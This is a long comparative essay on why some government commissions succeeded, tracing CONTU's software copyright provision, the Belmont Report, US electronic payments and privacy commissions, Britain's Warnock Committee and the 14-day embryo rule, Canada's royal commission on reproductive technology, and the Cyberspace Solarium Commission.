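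Lawyers and judges had little else to explain the law, so they turned to CONTU's report. Digital Law Online's *Introduction to the Online Version* notes that most court decisions on whether copyright covers programs have cited it. A commission that drafts a law may therefore influence both its text and how judges read it.

But Congress made one significant change in the 1980 law, replacing CONTU's "rightful possessor" with "owner". Someone who leases a program, or receives a copy under a licence, can possess it lawfully without owning it. CONTU's wording would have protected that person, but the enacted law might not.

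The change mattered in 1993, in *MAI Systems v. Peak Computer*. Peak repaired MAI computers. When a technician switched on a customer's machine to look for a fault, the machine loaded MAI's software into temporary memory. A federal appeals court decided that this made a copy, and that section 117 did not excuse the copying because MAI's customers had only licensed the software. Under CONTU's wording, the customers would have had a good argument that they were rightful possessors and could authorise Peak to make the copy.

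Stern had thought CONTU was wrong about temporary memory. He compared a program held there to a message written in sand, because it disappears when the power goes off. The court in *MAI* took the opposite view, citing CONTU's report. It accepted the commission's reason for an exemption but denied the exemption to the people who needed it.

In 1998 Congress protected people who start a computer to maintain or repair it, but it kept the word "owner", and courts still disagreed about what that word meant. In 2005 an appeals court in New York considered whether a customer had paid for a copy and could keep it indefinitely. In 2010 the court that had decided *MAI* gave more weight to the terms of the licence, which the seller writes.

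PolicyRisk's *Title 17, §117* shows that CONTU's main provisions were still in federal law in 2026, with "owner" in place of the commission's "rightful possessor". CONTU did very well on uptake and durability. But many software companies can keep a customer outside section 117 by licensing a program instead of selling it, so the provision does not do everything the commission intended. CONTU would not have prevented this entirely, because it was willing to let companies forbid adaptations by contract.

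### The halt on fetal research

The National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research was partly a crisis commission, one created in response to a disaster or scandal. Congress created it after newspapers revealed in July 1972 that the U.S. Public Health Service had followed hundreds of Black men with syphilis in Alabama for forty years without treating the disease.

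Congress set out the commission's mandate in the *National Research Act* (1974). The Secretary of Health, Education, and Welfare chose the eleven members. Exactly five had to have done research on human subjects, so researchers were well represented but could not outvote the other six.

The mandate was broad. The members had to identify the ethical principles behind all research on people, write guidelines and examine the use of brain surgery to change behaviour. They also had to study consent by children, prisoners and people in mental institutions, and consider how advances in medicine might affect society.

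Research on living fetuses was the most urgent subject. The Supreme Court had established a right to abortion in January 1973, and opponents feared that scientists would experiment on fetuses before or after an abortion. Congress barred the Secretary from conducting or supporting such research until the commission had made its recommendations, unless the purpose was to help the fetus survive. The commission had about four months to make them after all its members took office.

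A temporary halt like this gives scientists who want to resume work a reason to want the report quickly. The halt ended once the commission made its recommendations, so the commission could not extend it indefinitely without missing its own deadline, and the Secretary could not prolong it by ignoring the recommendations. The halt covered only research that the department carried out or paid for. The commission reported in the spring of 1975, and the department issued rules that August.

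Those rules also unintentionally blocked federal funding for research on in vitro fertilisation. They required an ethics board to review every funding proposal for such research, but the department let the board lapse in 1980 and did not replace it. Researchers could not get federal money until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. The 1974 halt carried less risk of continuing indefinitely because the law tied its end to a particular event with a deadline.

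### The duty to respond

The National Research Act also made it difficult for the Secretary to ignore the commission's main recommendations. After receiving one, the Secretary had to:

- publish it within 60 days and invite comments;
- decide within another 180 days whether the proposed action was appropriate;
- publish the reasons for any refusal.

The commission could expect an answer within about eight months. If the Secretary accepted a recommendation, the department had to act "as expeditiously as is feasible". A minister who would readily ignore a report may be less willing to sign a weak reason for rejecting it, particularly after the public has commented.

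However, the law set no fixed deadline for carrying out an accepted recommendation and no penalty for a late answer. The duty also did not cover the commission's wider study of medicine and society.

The department issued rules on research with prisoners in 1978 and with children in 1983. In 1978 it also proposed rules for people in mental institutions, but it never adopted them. All three groups came under the same commission and the same duty to respond, so the duty evidently did not guarantee a rule.

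Congress nevertheless repeated the arrangement in November 1978, when *Public Law 95-622* (1978) created a successor, the President's Commission for the Study of Ethical Problems in Medicine and Biomedical and Behavioral Research. *Duties of Commission*, the relevant part of the U.S. Code, placed a similar duty on every federal agency that received a recommendation from the new commission.

### The Belmont Report and the rules of 1981

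The National Commission's best-known work is the Belmont Report, named after the conference centre in Maryland where the members discussed it. They completed it in September 1978, and the department published it the following April. It set out three principles:

- **Respect for persons** means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who cannot, so researchers must obtain informed consent.
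- **Beneficence** means avoiding harm and seeking benefits, so researchers must weigh the risks against what they hope to gain.
- **Justice** means sharing the burdens and benefits fairly, so researchers must not choose subjects merely because they are poor or easy to control.

The Alabama study violated all three principles. The researchers deceived the men, withheld treatment that would have helped them, and chose poor Black men to bear the risk. But the principles are less useful when they conflict. For example, a trial on young children may help other children even though the subjects are too young to consent, and the report gives no formula for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

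The commission asked the department to adopt the whole Belmont report as a statement of policy, whereas most of its other reports proposed particular rules. The commission's report on institutional review boards, the local committees that approve research, was closer to a set of instructions. In January 1981 the department issued general rules on review boards and informed consent that drew on the commission's work.

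The National Research Act had already required institutions seeking federal research grants to set up the boards, so the commission did not invent them. The department also changed its draft in response to social scientists, who objected that a committee designed to review drug trials should not have to approve every interview. The final rules exempted many surveys and interviews.

In 1991 other federal agencies adopted the main part of the rules, which became known as the Common Rule. The government proposed a major revision in September 2015. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Congress needs to update human research regulations* (2016) describes a report by a committee that wanted the government to withdraw the proposal until a new national commission studied the subject. The government issued the revised rule anyway in January 2017.

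The revised rule still relies on informed consent and review boards, and researchers still learn the three Belmont principles. The National Commission's work has been the most durable of the four, probably in part because its principles are not tied to any particular technology or procedure, so new kinds of research do not make them obsolete.

### Electronic payments

In the early 1970s, banks were beginning to use cash machines, direct deposit of wages, and shop terminals that could take money straight from a customer's account. Congress created the National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers in October 1974. The law creating it, reprinted in the U.S. Code (2011), gave it $2 million, subpoena power and 26 seats. Twelve seats went to federal officials or their delegates, two to state regulators, seven to businesses, and five to people with no substantial interest in the industry.

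The commission had to consider nine matters, some of which were in tension with each other. For example, it was supposed to minimize government involvement while giving consumers as much privacy and convenience as possible.

The commission also lost over a year at the start, and its staff was not in place until the spring of 1976. Winkler, in *The National Commission on Electronic Fund Transfers* (1977), describes delays over the chairman and a dispute over the executive director, whom critics suspected of planning to return to a company in the business.

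While Congress waited for a chairman, Senator William Proxmire proposed a moratorium on developing electronic payments until lawmakers had reviewed the commission's report. Congress rejected the idea and let the experiments continue. Winkler feared that once companies as large as AT&T and IBM had invested in new systems, changing them might be too expensive.

The Federal Reserve Board (1977) thought electronic payments were developing more slowly than many people had predicted. It told a congressional committee that banks, businesses and consumers were unsure of their rights and liabilities. If the Board was right, a halt would have protected consumers from a system that was not spreading very fast, and a clear law would have helped the industry as well as its customers.

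The Board gave this testimony on October 4, 1977, more than three weeks before the date on the commission's final report, *EFT in the United States* (1977). The committee was already considering a detailed consumer bill that would limit customers' losses from unauthorised transfers, require informative statements and set deadlines for correcting mistakes. The Board supported most of these aims but objected to some of the costs, such as that of mailing a record of every automatic payment.

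Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in November 1978. The timing makes it unlikely that the final report prompted the legislation. The commission may have had some influence earlier, because its February 1977 interim report discussed consumer issues. But the Board named the commission as only one of several bodies that had recognised the need for safeguards.

Under the 1978 act, a customer's share of a loss depends on how soon the customer reports it. A customer who reports a stolen card within two business days of discovering the theft loses at most $50. After that the limit rises to $500. The Federal Reserve Board's *Electronic Fund Transfers* explains that customers may face unlimited later losses if they fail to report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of receiving the statement that lists it.

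If a thief takes $900 with a stolen card, a customer who calls the bank the next day loses no more than $50, even if the thief found the PIN written on the card. According to the National Law Review, the bank cannot use such carelessness to make the customer pay more. The law was still in force in May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA)*.

The commission had much less success with privacy, on which it made 19 recommendations. *Selected Electronic Funds Transfer Issues* (1982), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), found that the laws passed since 1977 reflected only a few of them. A customer could now get notice when a federal agency sought bank records, and had 10 to 14 days to object. But no law prevented anyone from using payment systems to track where people were, or required a customer's consent before a bank gave information to another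 company. OTA's director had held one of the commission's seats, so the office was not completely independent, but it compared the proposals with the laws one by one.

### Privacy

The Privacy Protection Study Commission was a substitute for stronger action. In 1974 Senator Sam Ervin had proposed a permanent federal privacy board and rules for private organisations as well as the government. President Ford opposed a new regulatory body. The Privacy Act that Congress passed on December 31, 1974 applied mainly to federal agencies and left private organisations' records to a temporary commission.

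The resulting mandate, which OTA quotes, required the commission to study the data banks and information systems of "governmental, regional, and private organizations" and decide how far the Privacy Act's requirements should apply to them. It covered banks, insurers, employers, hospitals, schools and the police. By contrast, CONTU had to decide how one law applied to computers and photocopiers.

In July 1977 the commission published *Personal Privacy in an Information Society*, with well over a hundred recommendations. It wanted organisations to collect no more than they needed, let people see and correct their records, and respect clear limits on disclosure. It recommended different rules for different kinds of records, with voluntary action in some areas, rather than one general privacy law for all private organisations. It also wanted a permanent federal body to oversee privacy, which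 Congress did not create.

The clearest early success was the Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978, which Congress passed in the same bill as the Electronic Fund Transfer Act. It restricted access to bank records by federal agencies, but not by state and local governments or private companies. The commission deserves only part of the credit, because the payments commission had made similar proposals. Winkler reports that members of Congress also introduced several bills in response to *United States v. Miller*, the 1976 case in which the Supreme Court decided that people had no legitimate expectation of privacy in their bank records.

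In April 1979 President Jimmy Carter sent Congress a package of privacy bills. OTA describes two that dealt with financial records. One would have let customers sue an institution that violated their expectation of confidentiality, and the other would have protected information as it moved through a payment network. Congress passed neither before its term ended in January 1981. OTA judged that most of the commission's recommendations relevant to electronic payments "have not been implemented".

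The obvious opponents were the organisations that kept records and the police and intelligence agencies that wanted to use them. Businesses would have to pay for notices, copies and corrections, while each customer would gain little and so had less reason to lobby. Police could argue that extra procedures would slow investigations. These motives are strong, but they do not show how much each group contributed to the failure of a particular bill.

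For banks, at least, cost was not an overwhelming objection. OTA cites a bankers' association's 1979 study of 18 banks, which concluded that the commission's proposals would cost banks considerably less than they would cost retail lenders, because banks already followed many of them. The largest initial expense would be a mass mailing to explain their policies, and banks could save money by including the explanation with regular statements. But the association also expected new legal rights to lead to more lawsuits.

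Another survey that year suggests that good practice was less consistent. Researchers approached 130 of the 300 largest commercial banks, and 34 replied. About three quarters of those did not tell customers that they routinely disclosed information to government agencies. The figure is only a rough guide because so few banks replied, and banks with poor practices may have been less likely to do so.

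Congress later protected particular kinds of records, including cable subscriptions in 1984 and video rentals in 1988. These laws resemble the commission's approach of making separate rules for each subject, but they had more immediate causes. Congress acted on video rentals, for example, after a newspaper published a list of films that a Supreme Court nominee's family had rented.

A bill for a general national privacy law passed a House committee 53 to 2 in 2022 but never reached a vote of the full House, and a successor stalled in 2024. The 1977 commission had not asked for such a law, so the neglect of its proposals for insurers, employers and other private record-keepers is a better measure of its failure.

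### What separates success from failure

| | Software copyright | Human subjects | Electronic payments | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Computers and photocopying | All research on people, plus several special subjects | One group of technologies, with nine matters to consider | Personal records of all kinds |
| Who had to act | Congress | Mainly one department | Congress and regulators | Congress, agencies, states and businesses |
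| Legal drafting | Full text of a new section | Detailed advice for rules | Mainly proposals for others to draft | Mainly proposals for others to draft |
| Duty to respond | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hold while it worked | Existing law on computer uses frozen | Fetal research halted | Proposed and rejected | None |
| Opposition | Little from the computer industry | Social scientists, who won exemptions | Mostly over costs and details | Organisations that kept or used records |
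| Result | Enacted almost word for word | Lasting federal rules | Consumer law passed, most privacy proposals not | A few proposals enacted |

Four cases are enough to show that a commission can succeed even if the government has no duty to respond to it, its mandate is broad, or its members disagree. Congress enacted CONTU's proposals without being required to respond to them, and the National Commission succeeded with a very broad mandate. Rhoda Karpatkin of Consumers Union joined Hersey in dissenting from CONTU's software proposals, and David Louisell, a law professor, dissented from some of the National Commission's advice on fetal research.

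The National Commission's success also suggests that the breadth of a commission's subject may matter less than the number of people who have to act on its advice. The National Commission covered subjects ranging from drug trials to brain surgery, but it sent most of its advice to one Secretary who already controlled research funds and could issue rules. The privacy commission needed action from Congress, state governments and thousands of private organisations, any of which could wait for the others.

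The payments commission allows a closer comparison because the same members worked on both consumer protection and privacy under the same mandate. Congress passed a consumer law but adopted few of the privacy proposals. The commission's size, its budget and the lack of a duty to respond to its proposals were the same in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Demand and opposition probably explain at least part of it. Banks stood to gain more from clear rules on lost cards, which might persuade more people to use electronic payments, than from limits on how they could use customers' information. But this evidence is also imperfect, because the consumer bill already had supporters in Congress before the commission finished.

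It is much harder to explain why CONTU succeeded and the privacy commission failed. CONTU had a narrower subject, a finished draft, little opposition from industry and a placeholder in the law that Congress expected to replace. The privacy commission had none of these advantages, so comparing the two cannot show which advantage mattered most. Tama's statistics on a larger group of commissions also link narrow mandates to success.

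CONTU could draft a complete law partly because its software question was small enough to fit into one section. A privacy law covering every hospital, bank and employer would have been much longer and would have given more people something to oppose. Congress may have given the privacy commission such a broad subject because lawmakers could not agree on rules for private organisations in 1974. If so, that disagreement would also explain the commission's poor result.

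Draft legislation probably helps when lawmakers are willing to act but short of time, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission later used it much more heavily. CONTU's draft was so nearly ready that Congress could attach it to a patent bill with little discussion. But with so little discussion, Congress left no explanation of why "owner" had replaced "rightful possessor", and judges were still arguing about the word "owner" thirty years later.

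## Reproductive technology commissions in Britain and Canada

Embryo research raised questions about abortion, religion and the family that software copyright had not. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins an egg and sperm in a laboratory, and a doctor then transfers the embryo to a woman's womb. The first baby conceived this way, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. IVF often produces more embryos than a patient needs, and scientists wanted to study the spare ones.

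Britain and Canada are both parliamentary democracies with public health services, and both appointed a commission on reproductive technology. Britain passed a law about eight years after appointing its commission, and the law and the regulator it created are still in place. Canada took more than fourteen years to pass its law. The Supreme Court of Canada struck down much of it in 2010, and the government closed the regulator soon afterwards.

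### How the Warnock Committee chose 14 days

The British government appointed its committee of inquiry in July 1982 under Mary Warnock, an Oxford philosopher. The sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Anne McLaren, a biologist, was the senior scientist. In *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report*, Franklin (2019) used the committee's declassified files to reconstruct how it reached its best-known decision. The members all supported IVF, but some did not want to allow research on embryos.

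On November 9, 1983, fifteen of the sixteen committee members spent a whole day on embryo research. They began with a count of the letters received. Eight supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and 284 opposed experiments on embryos. The count is poor evidence of public opinion, because people who write to an inquiry are not a representative sample and anti-abortion groups were well organised. But the members could see from it that any report in favour of research would meet strong opposition.

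The members asked how much protection an embryo should have. They had already agreed not to decide when life begins, which they considered a matter of belief as much as science. In a paper, the committee's officials listed possible time limits for research on embryos: five or six days, when the embryo starts to implant in the womb; eleven or twelve days, when implantation ends; and fourteen days. They warned that a limit based on how long scientists could keep an embryo alive would be somewhat arbitrary, since a technical breakthrough could overturn it.

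The committee therefore looked for a change in the embryo itself. In the first days after fertilisation, the egg divides into a ball of cells, most of which will form the placenta and membranes. Only a small disc, which the officials called "the embryo proper", develops into the fetus. At about 15 days a band called the primitive streak appears on the disc and marks where the body will form. Until around that time the disc can still split into identical twins, so the committee could argue that no single individual had begun to develop.

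The committee's report of July 1984 recommended allowing licensed research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation and making later research a crime. Three members opposed all embryo research. Four others would have allowed research on embryos left over from treatment but opposed creating embryos for research, so the committee split nine to seven in favour of allowing their creation.

### From a near ban to the 1990 Act

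Parliament nearly did the opposite of what the committee recommended. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have allowed doctors to create an embryo only to help a particular woman have a child. Opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay the bill until it ran out of time.

In 1985, before Britain had a law on embryo research, the Medical Research Council, which funds research, and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority that included lay members. It inspected clinics, approved research projects and applied the 14-day limit, although it had no legal power to close a laboratory. Unlike federally funded fetal research in the United States in 1974, embryo research in Britain continued under supervision while politicians decided what the law should be.

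In April 1990 the government let MPs choose between two versions of a clause, one banning embryo research and the other allowing it under licence for up to 14 days. They voted 364 to 193 to allow it. Days earlier, Robert Winston and his colleagues had reported the first pregnancies from embryos tested for their sex, a technique that could help couples avoid passing on diseases that mainly affect boys.

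Support for a ban had fallen by only 45 votes since 1985, while opposition had risen by 298. Some MPs had changed their minds or lost their seats, but most of the difference came from higher turnout. The five-year delay probably helped the researchers, because it gave them time to organise, show that licensing could work and offer patients a benefit. If the government had pushed for an early decision, Parliament might well have banned the research.

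The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work in 1991. The HFEA licenses and inspects fertility clinics and embryo research. It was the first regulator of its kind in the world, according to its 2026 briefing for members of Parliament, *House of Lords debate*. Its chief executive, Peter Thompson, said in a 2024 speech that the Act "closely follows the outlines of the Warnock Report" (*HFEA Chief Executive, Peter Thompson, on the special status of the embryo*). In an interview for the Progress Educational Trust's *Meeting Mary Warnock*, Warnock named the regulator and the 14-day rule as the two best things the committee had done.

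The committee failed by Tama's two-year measure because its main proposals took more than six years to become law. Only a ban on commercial surrogacy agencies became law within two years, in 1985.

### Was the 14-day line a principle?

The argument from twinning is incomplete, because an embryo that might still become two people does not obviously deserve less protection than one that can become only one. Anyone who thinks an embryo has a right to life from fertilisation will reject all research, as the three dissenters did. Day 14 also has no special significance for those who think protection should depend on the ability to feel pain, since the embryo has no nervous system at that point.

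Critics have therefore called the limit a political compromise presented as a principle. Anna Smajdor, an ethicist at the University of Oslo, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body* that it may have been just "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept". When the committee chose 14 days, scientists could keep embryos alive for only a few days, so the limit hardly restricted them.

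The committee's files give the critics some support. The officials' paper introduced the idea of a "pre-embryonic period" in a clumsy sentence that Franklin thinks someone added in a hurry. "Pre-embryo" later became popular with supporters of research. David Davies, who had sat on the committee, complained in *Nature* in 1986 that these supporters were manipulating words to influence an ethical debate.

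Warnock admitted that the exact number of days was partly a matter of choice. But BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her as saying that the committee had not drawn 14 "out of a hat", and that a law needs a clear limit because "everyone can count up to 14". The Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14-day rule* explains that she preferred a number of days to a stage of development because laboratories could apply it consistently and inspectors could check it.

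This argument supports having a fixed limit more than it supports 14 days in particular, since a limit of 10 or 20 days would be just as easy to count. The critics are right that biology did not require 14 days, but that does not make the rule a bad one. Parliament had to choose a limit that people with incompatible beliefs could live with, much as it has to choose a voting age. If the committee made a mistake, it was letting the biology look more decisive than it was. When scientists later asked for a longer limit, people had reason to suspect that the principle would change with the technology.

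### The limit begins to matter

For about 25 years the rule restricted almost no researchers. *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule*, from Lancaster University, reports that in 2016 two research groups, in Britain and the United States, kept embryos alive for 12 to 13 days. The previous technical limit was about seven. By then other countries had copied the rule. In *How long should we grow human embryos in the lab*, a post for London's Science Museum, Highfield counted 12 countries with the limit in law.

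A workshop held after the 2016 experiments did not find a strong case for change. Its chair thought Parliament would want "a much more clearly articulated scientific case", according to the Nuffield Foundation's *Nuffield Council on Bioethics publishes collection of views*. By November 2024 the HFEA had decided there was a strong case. It recommended allowing research for up to 28 days, with each project having to justify the time it needed. Thompson said that research after day 14 could help explain early pregnancy problems and congenital diseases, and that since embryo research was already lawful, it was ethical to get as much as possible out of each embryo. The second argument would equally support research on day 29 or day 60, beyond the recommended limit.

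On December 8, 2026, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethical questions in medicine and biology, recommended a 30-day limit on embryo research. This would let researchers study early organ formation and the closure of the neural tube, which develops into the brain and spinal cord. Each project going beyond 14 days would have its own limit of up to 30 days, written into its licence and enforced by the HFEA.

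The council had also consulted more than 200 people, about 100 of them at a "citizens' summit" that met six times in February and March 2026. The organisers did not ask them to vote on a policy. Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) reports that most wanted a fixed legal limit but disagreed about where to set it, and that they did not want research to continue once an embryo could feel pain. These discussions are good evidence of support for a limit, but not for one of 30 days. Smajdor also objects that the public hears about the benefits of longer research mainly from scientists, who have the most to gain from it. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, welcomed the proposal, saying that scientists understand little about development between days 14 and 30.

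The government has not changed the law. In a House of Lords debate on June 4, 2026, a minister said there was no time for reform in the current parliamentary session (Hansard, 2026). Ruth Deech, a former head of the HFEA, wanted a committee to start work on a new bill, but acknowledged the risk that legislators would "pile in with restrictions". Warnock had expressed a similar fear in a comment for the Progress Educational Trust, where she said that changing the limit would need another elaborate inquiry and might put at risk everything gained since 1990. The limit has lasted partly because its supporters are reluctant to let Parliament discuss it again.

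The regulator's powers are also out of date. Britain had just over 6,000 IVF patients in 1991 and more than 52,000 in 2023, and patients now pay privately for 73 percent of treatment. The HFEA still cannot fine a clinic, so for a serious breach it may have to suspend or remove a licence, which can disrupt treatment for the clinic's patients. It has no authority over companies that arrange treatment online, such as Apricity, which closed suddenly in December 2024.

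In the Lords debate, Winston said that the HFEA was "no longer fit for purpose" and that specialists abroad laughed at it. Deech replied that other countries had admired and copied it. Neither was neutral, since Deech had run the HFEA and it had inspected Winston's laboratory. Still, the number of patients and the HFEA's inability to issue fines are not in dispute, and they suggest that a law can remain in force for decades without keeping up with the field it regulates.

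### Canada's royal commission

In Canada, a coalition concerned about women's health lobbied Prime Minister Brian Mulroney to create the commission, drafted a mandate and listed about forty people who might serve, according to *The Federal Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies*, a chapter by Maureen McTeer. McTeer, a lawyer, became one of the commissioners.

The Canadian government appointed the commission in October 1989 under Patricia Baird, a medical geneticist. Its members came from medicine, law, religion and sociology, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *New Reproductive Technologies, Royal Commission on*. They had to study the "social, ethical, health, research, legal and economic implications" of current and future reproductive technologies. *Is Care Enough (1994)*, an article in the Dalhousie Law Journal, compared this to asking them "to report back on the meaning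 of life".

The commissioners soon quarrelled over who controlled the research. McTeer and three colleagues, Louise Vandelac, Martin Hébert and Bruce Hatfield, complained that Baird ran the commission without properly consulting them and withheld information about its studies. In December 1991 they took the dispute to court, and the government dismissed all four. Baird and four others finished the work.

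Canada's Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies cost about $28 million and reported in November 1993. Its report, *Proceed with care*, had 1,275 pages and 293 recommendations, according to *Reproductive Technologies*, a Government of Canada summary for Parliament. The commission judged some uses of the technologies unethical and others potentially beneficial. It recommended a national system to license and monitor the technologies, and a 14-day limit on embryo research.

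*On reproductive technologies*, by the civil liberties group BCCLA, praised the report as "a mine of information." To make the report usable, the commissioners grouped their recommendations by who would have to carry them out. Because embryo research was still new in Canada, they saw an unusual chance to ["anticipate rather than react to" new developments]().

Canada's Royal Commission on New Reproductive Technologies lost that chance through no fault of its own, because Parliament did not pass a law until after scientists had cloned a sheep and grown stem cells from human embryos.

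### A moratorium, three lapsed bills and a court ruling

In July 1995 Canada's health minister, Diane Marleau, asked clinics and researchers to observe a voluntary moratorium on nine practices, including human cloning, commercial surrogacy and the sale of eggs and sperm. An advisory committee monitored compliance, but nobody had the power to license clinics or punish them for ignoring the request.

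The government introduced a bill in 1996, which lapsed when Prime Minister Jean Chrétien called an election the next year. Another bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in 2002, and its replacement lapsed the same way in 2003. Parliament passed the Assisted Human Reproduction Act in March 2004. It banned some practices, including human cloning, paying surrogates and keeping an embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. It allowed others under licence and created an agency, Assisted Human Reproduction Canada, to issue the licences.

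Quebec challenged the licensing system. Canada's constitution lets the federal Parliament make criminal law but leaves hospitals and most medical regulation to the provinces. Parliament could therefore make human cloning a crime, but Quebec argued that Parliament could not use the criminal law to supervise ordinary fertility treatment. In December 2010 the Supreme Court largely agreed. Four judges would have upheld all the disputed sections and four would have struck them all down. The ninth, Thomas Cromwell, upheld a few and rejected most of the licensing system.

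The agency opened in 2006 but never issued a licence, because the government had not completed the necessary regulations. The 2012 federal budget abolished it, and it had closed by the end of March 2013. The outright bans survived because Quebec had not challenged them. Prosecutors won their first conviction under the Act in 2013.

### Why the results differed

| Date | Britain | Canada |
|---|---|---|
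| 1982 | Warnock Committee appointed | |
| 1984 | Committee reports | |
| 1985 | Vote for a research ban; voluntary licensing begins | |
| 1989 | | Royal commission appointed |
| 1990 | Act passed | |
| 1991 | HFEA begins work | Four commissioners dismissed |
| 1993 | | Commission reports |
| 1995 | | Voluntary moratorium |
| 2004 | | Act passed |
| 2010 | | Supreme Court strikes down most of the licensing system |
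| 2012–13 | | Agency abolished and closed |
| 2026 | 14-day limit still in force; 30 days proposed | 14-day limit still in force |

Britain took eight years and four months from appointing its commission to passing a law, and Canada took fourteen years and five months. The Canadian commission's longer study accounts for about two years of the difference. Most of the rest arose after the commissions reported, because Britain then took a little over six years to legislate and Canada more than ten. Britain's Act has lasted 36 years, while Canada's licensing system lasted six years and nine months before the Supreme Court ruled against it.

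The British government made better use of the 14-day limit than Canada's did, because it gave MPs a separate choice on embryo research and so kept the most divisive question from defeating the rest of the bill. The limit by itself does not explain the difference between the two countries, since both commissions recommended it and both countries enacted it. The breadth of the Canadian commission's mandate does not explain much either, because Warnock's committee also had to consider the social, ethical and legal implications of the whole field.

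Britain's voluntary regulator probably helped too. By 1990 MPs could see how licensing worked, and the HFEA could take over a system clinics already knew. Under Canada's moratorium, people knew what to avoid, but nobody got practice in running a regulator. The comparison is imperfect because British doctors and scientists chose to set up their authority, which suggests they were already more willing to accept supervision.

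The dismissals damaged the Canadian commission's reputation, especially among the women's health campaigners who had wanted it. Warnock's committee handled disagreement better by printing the dissents. But the Canadian quarrel does little to explain the ten-year delay in legislation after the commission's report. Elections and the ends of parliamentary sessions stopped one bill after another, though a government that cared more about the subject could have found time sooner.

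The division of powers best explains why the Supreme Court struck down Canada's licensing system, since the British Parliament faced no comparable limit. It does not explain most of the delay, because Quebec brought its challenge only after the Act had passed. It also did not make the result inevitable, since one more vote would have saved the system.

In 2010 a new British government proposed to abolish the country's regulator, the HFEA, and give its work to other bodies, but it dropped the plan in 2013 after a public consultation. By then the HFEA had been licensing clinics for more than twenty years, and patients, doctors and researchers had reasons to defend it. Canada's agency, which closed in 2013, had never licensed anyone.

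## The Cyberspace Solarium Commission and the reversal of enacted reforms

Canada's bills on reproductive technology lapsed three times before Parliament passed one. The U.S. Cyberspace Solarium Commission ran less of that risk because it put many of its proposals into the defence bill that Congress passes every year. It published 82 recommendations on cybersecurity in March 2020, and nine months later 22 of its provisions were in that bill. But in October 2025 the body that tracks the commission's work found that the government had undone or weakened about a quarter of the reforms it had completed.

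### A broad mandate and no crisis

Congress created the commission in 2018 and asked it for a strategy to defend the country against serious cyberattacks. It was an agenda commission, Tama's term for one created to advance a policy goal when there is no crisis. Its recommendations ranged from military operations and diplomacy to elections, insurance and the way Congress organises its committees. The name came from a 1953 exercise in which President Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies towards the Soviet Union.

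*Recipe for Success* (2025) is the fullest account of how the commission worked. It comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute that houses the commission's successor body. The account relies heavily on interviews with staff, who naturally think well of the commission, but it is specific about what they did.

The commission had four members of Congress, four executive branch officials and six people from outside government. Senator Angus King of Maine, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, co-chaired it. The officials included the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security and the director of the FBI. One of the members from outside government ran Southern Company, an electric utility.

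Serving officials rarely sit on commissions that Congress creates, but some sat on the Solarium. Commissioner Suzanne Spaulding explained that most commissions work in secret and then give their report to the executive branch, which takes months to review it, and by then the administration may be nearly over. The Solarium's officials had already argued about the recommendations before the public saw them. An adviser said the officials took part because Congress might otherwise pass laws they didn't like.

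The staff conducted more than 300 interviews and took part in over 160 meetings and briefings with industry. Mark Montgomery, the commission's executive director and a retired rear admiral, estimated that 30 percent of the recommendations came out of this work. The commissioners met weekly, and the co-chairs attended every meeting. In an exercise modelled on Eisenhower's, staff applied their proposed strategies to hypothetical cyber emergencies while commissioners and other experts judged the results.

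The commissioners settled on a strategy they called "layered cyber deterrence". The United States would work with allies to discourage attacks, strengthen its defences so that attacks achieved less, and punish the countries and criminals responsible. To carry this out, the commission wanted a national cyber director in the White House, a cyber bureau in the State Department, and a stronger Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

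The subject of cybersecurity helped the commission reach agreement. One of its team leaders said that people arrived without "clearly preconceived notions of what the answer should be". Members of the two panels on pornography did arrive with such notions.

### The annual defence bill

Most bills in Congress fail because nobody finds time for them. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets military policy, is a must-pass bill that Congress enacts every year, so legislators try to attach other measures to it. A measure has a good chance of being included if its text is ready, someone on an armed services committee wants it and nobody important objects. Once it is in the bill, opponents can stop it only by removing it or defeating the whole bill. President Trump vetoed the NDAA for fiscal year 2021 for reasons unrelated to the commission, and Congress overrode the veto.

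The commission prepared for this route from the start. Its staff turned 54 of the 82 recommendations into more than 250 pages of draft legislation, whereas CONTU had drafted one section of copyright law. Representative Jim Langevin, a commissioner, chaired a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee. King sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, where Montgomery had once been policy director. When the co-chairs presented their report to a House subcommittee in 2020, a member introduced them as "both colleagues and friends".

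The commission was also lucky in its timing. The pandemic shut down much of the usual lobbying just as the report came out, and Montgomery said that people looking for material to put in the defence bill found the commission's text among the most accessible. One case can't show how much of the commission's success came from timing and how much from its draft bills or its members' committee posts.

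The 2021 bill created the Office of the National Cyber Director. It also let CISA use subpoenas to identify the owners of vulnerable equipment, and the agency has since contacted more than 3,000 organisations this way. The bill for fiscal year 2023 wrote the State Department's new cyber bureau into law. A commission on artificial intelligence also used the annual bill for its proposals.

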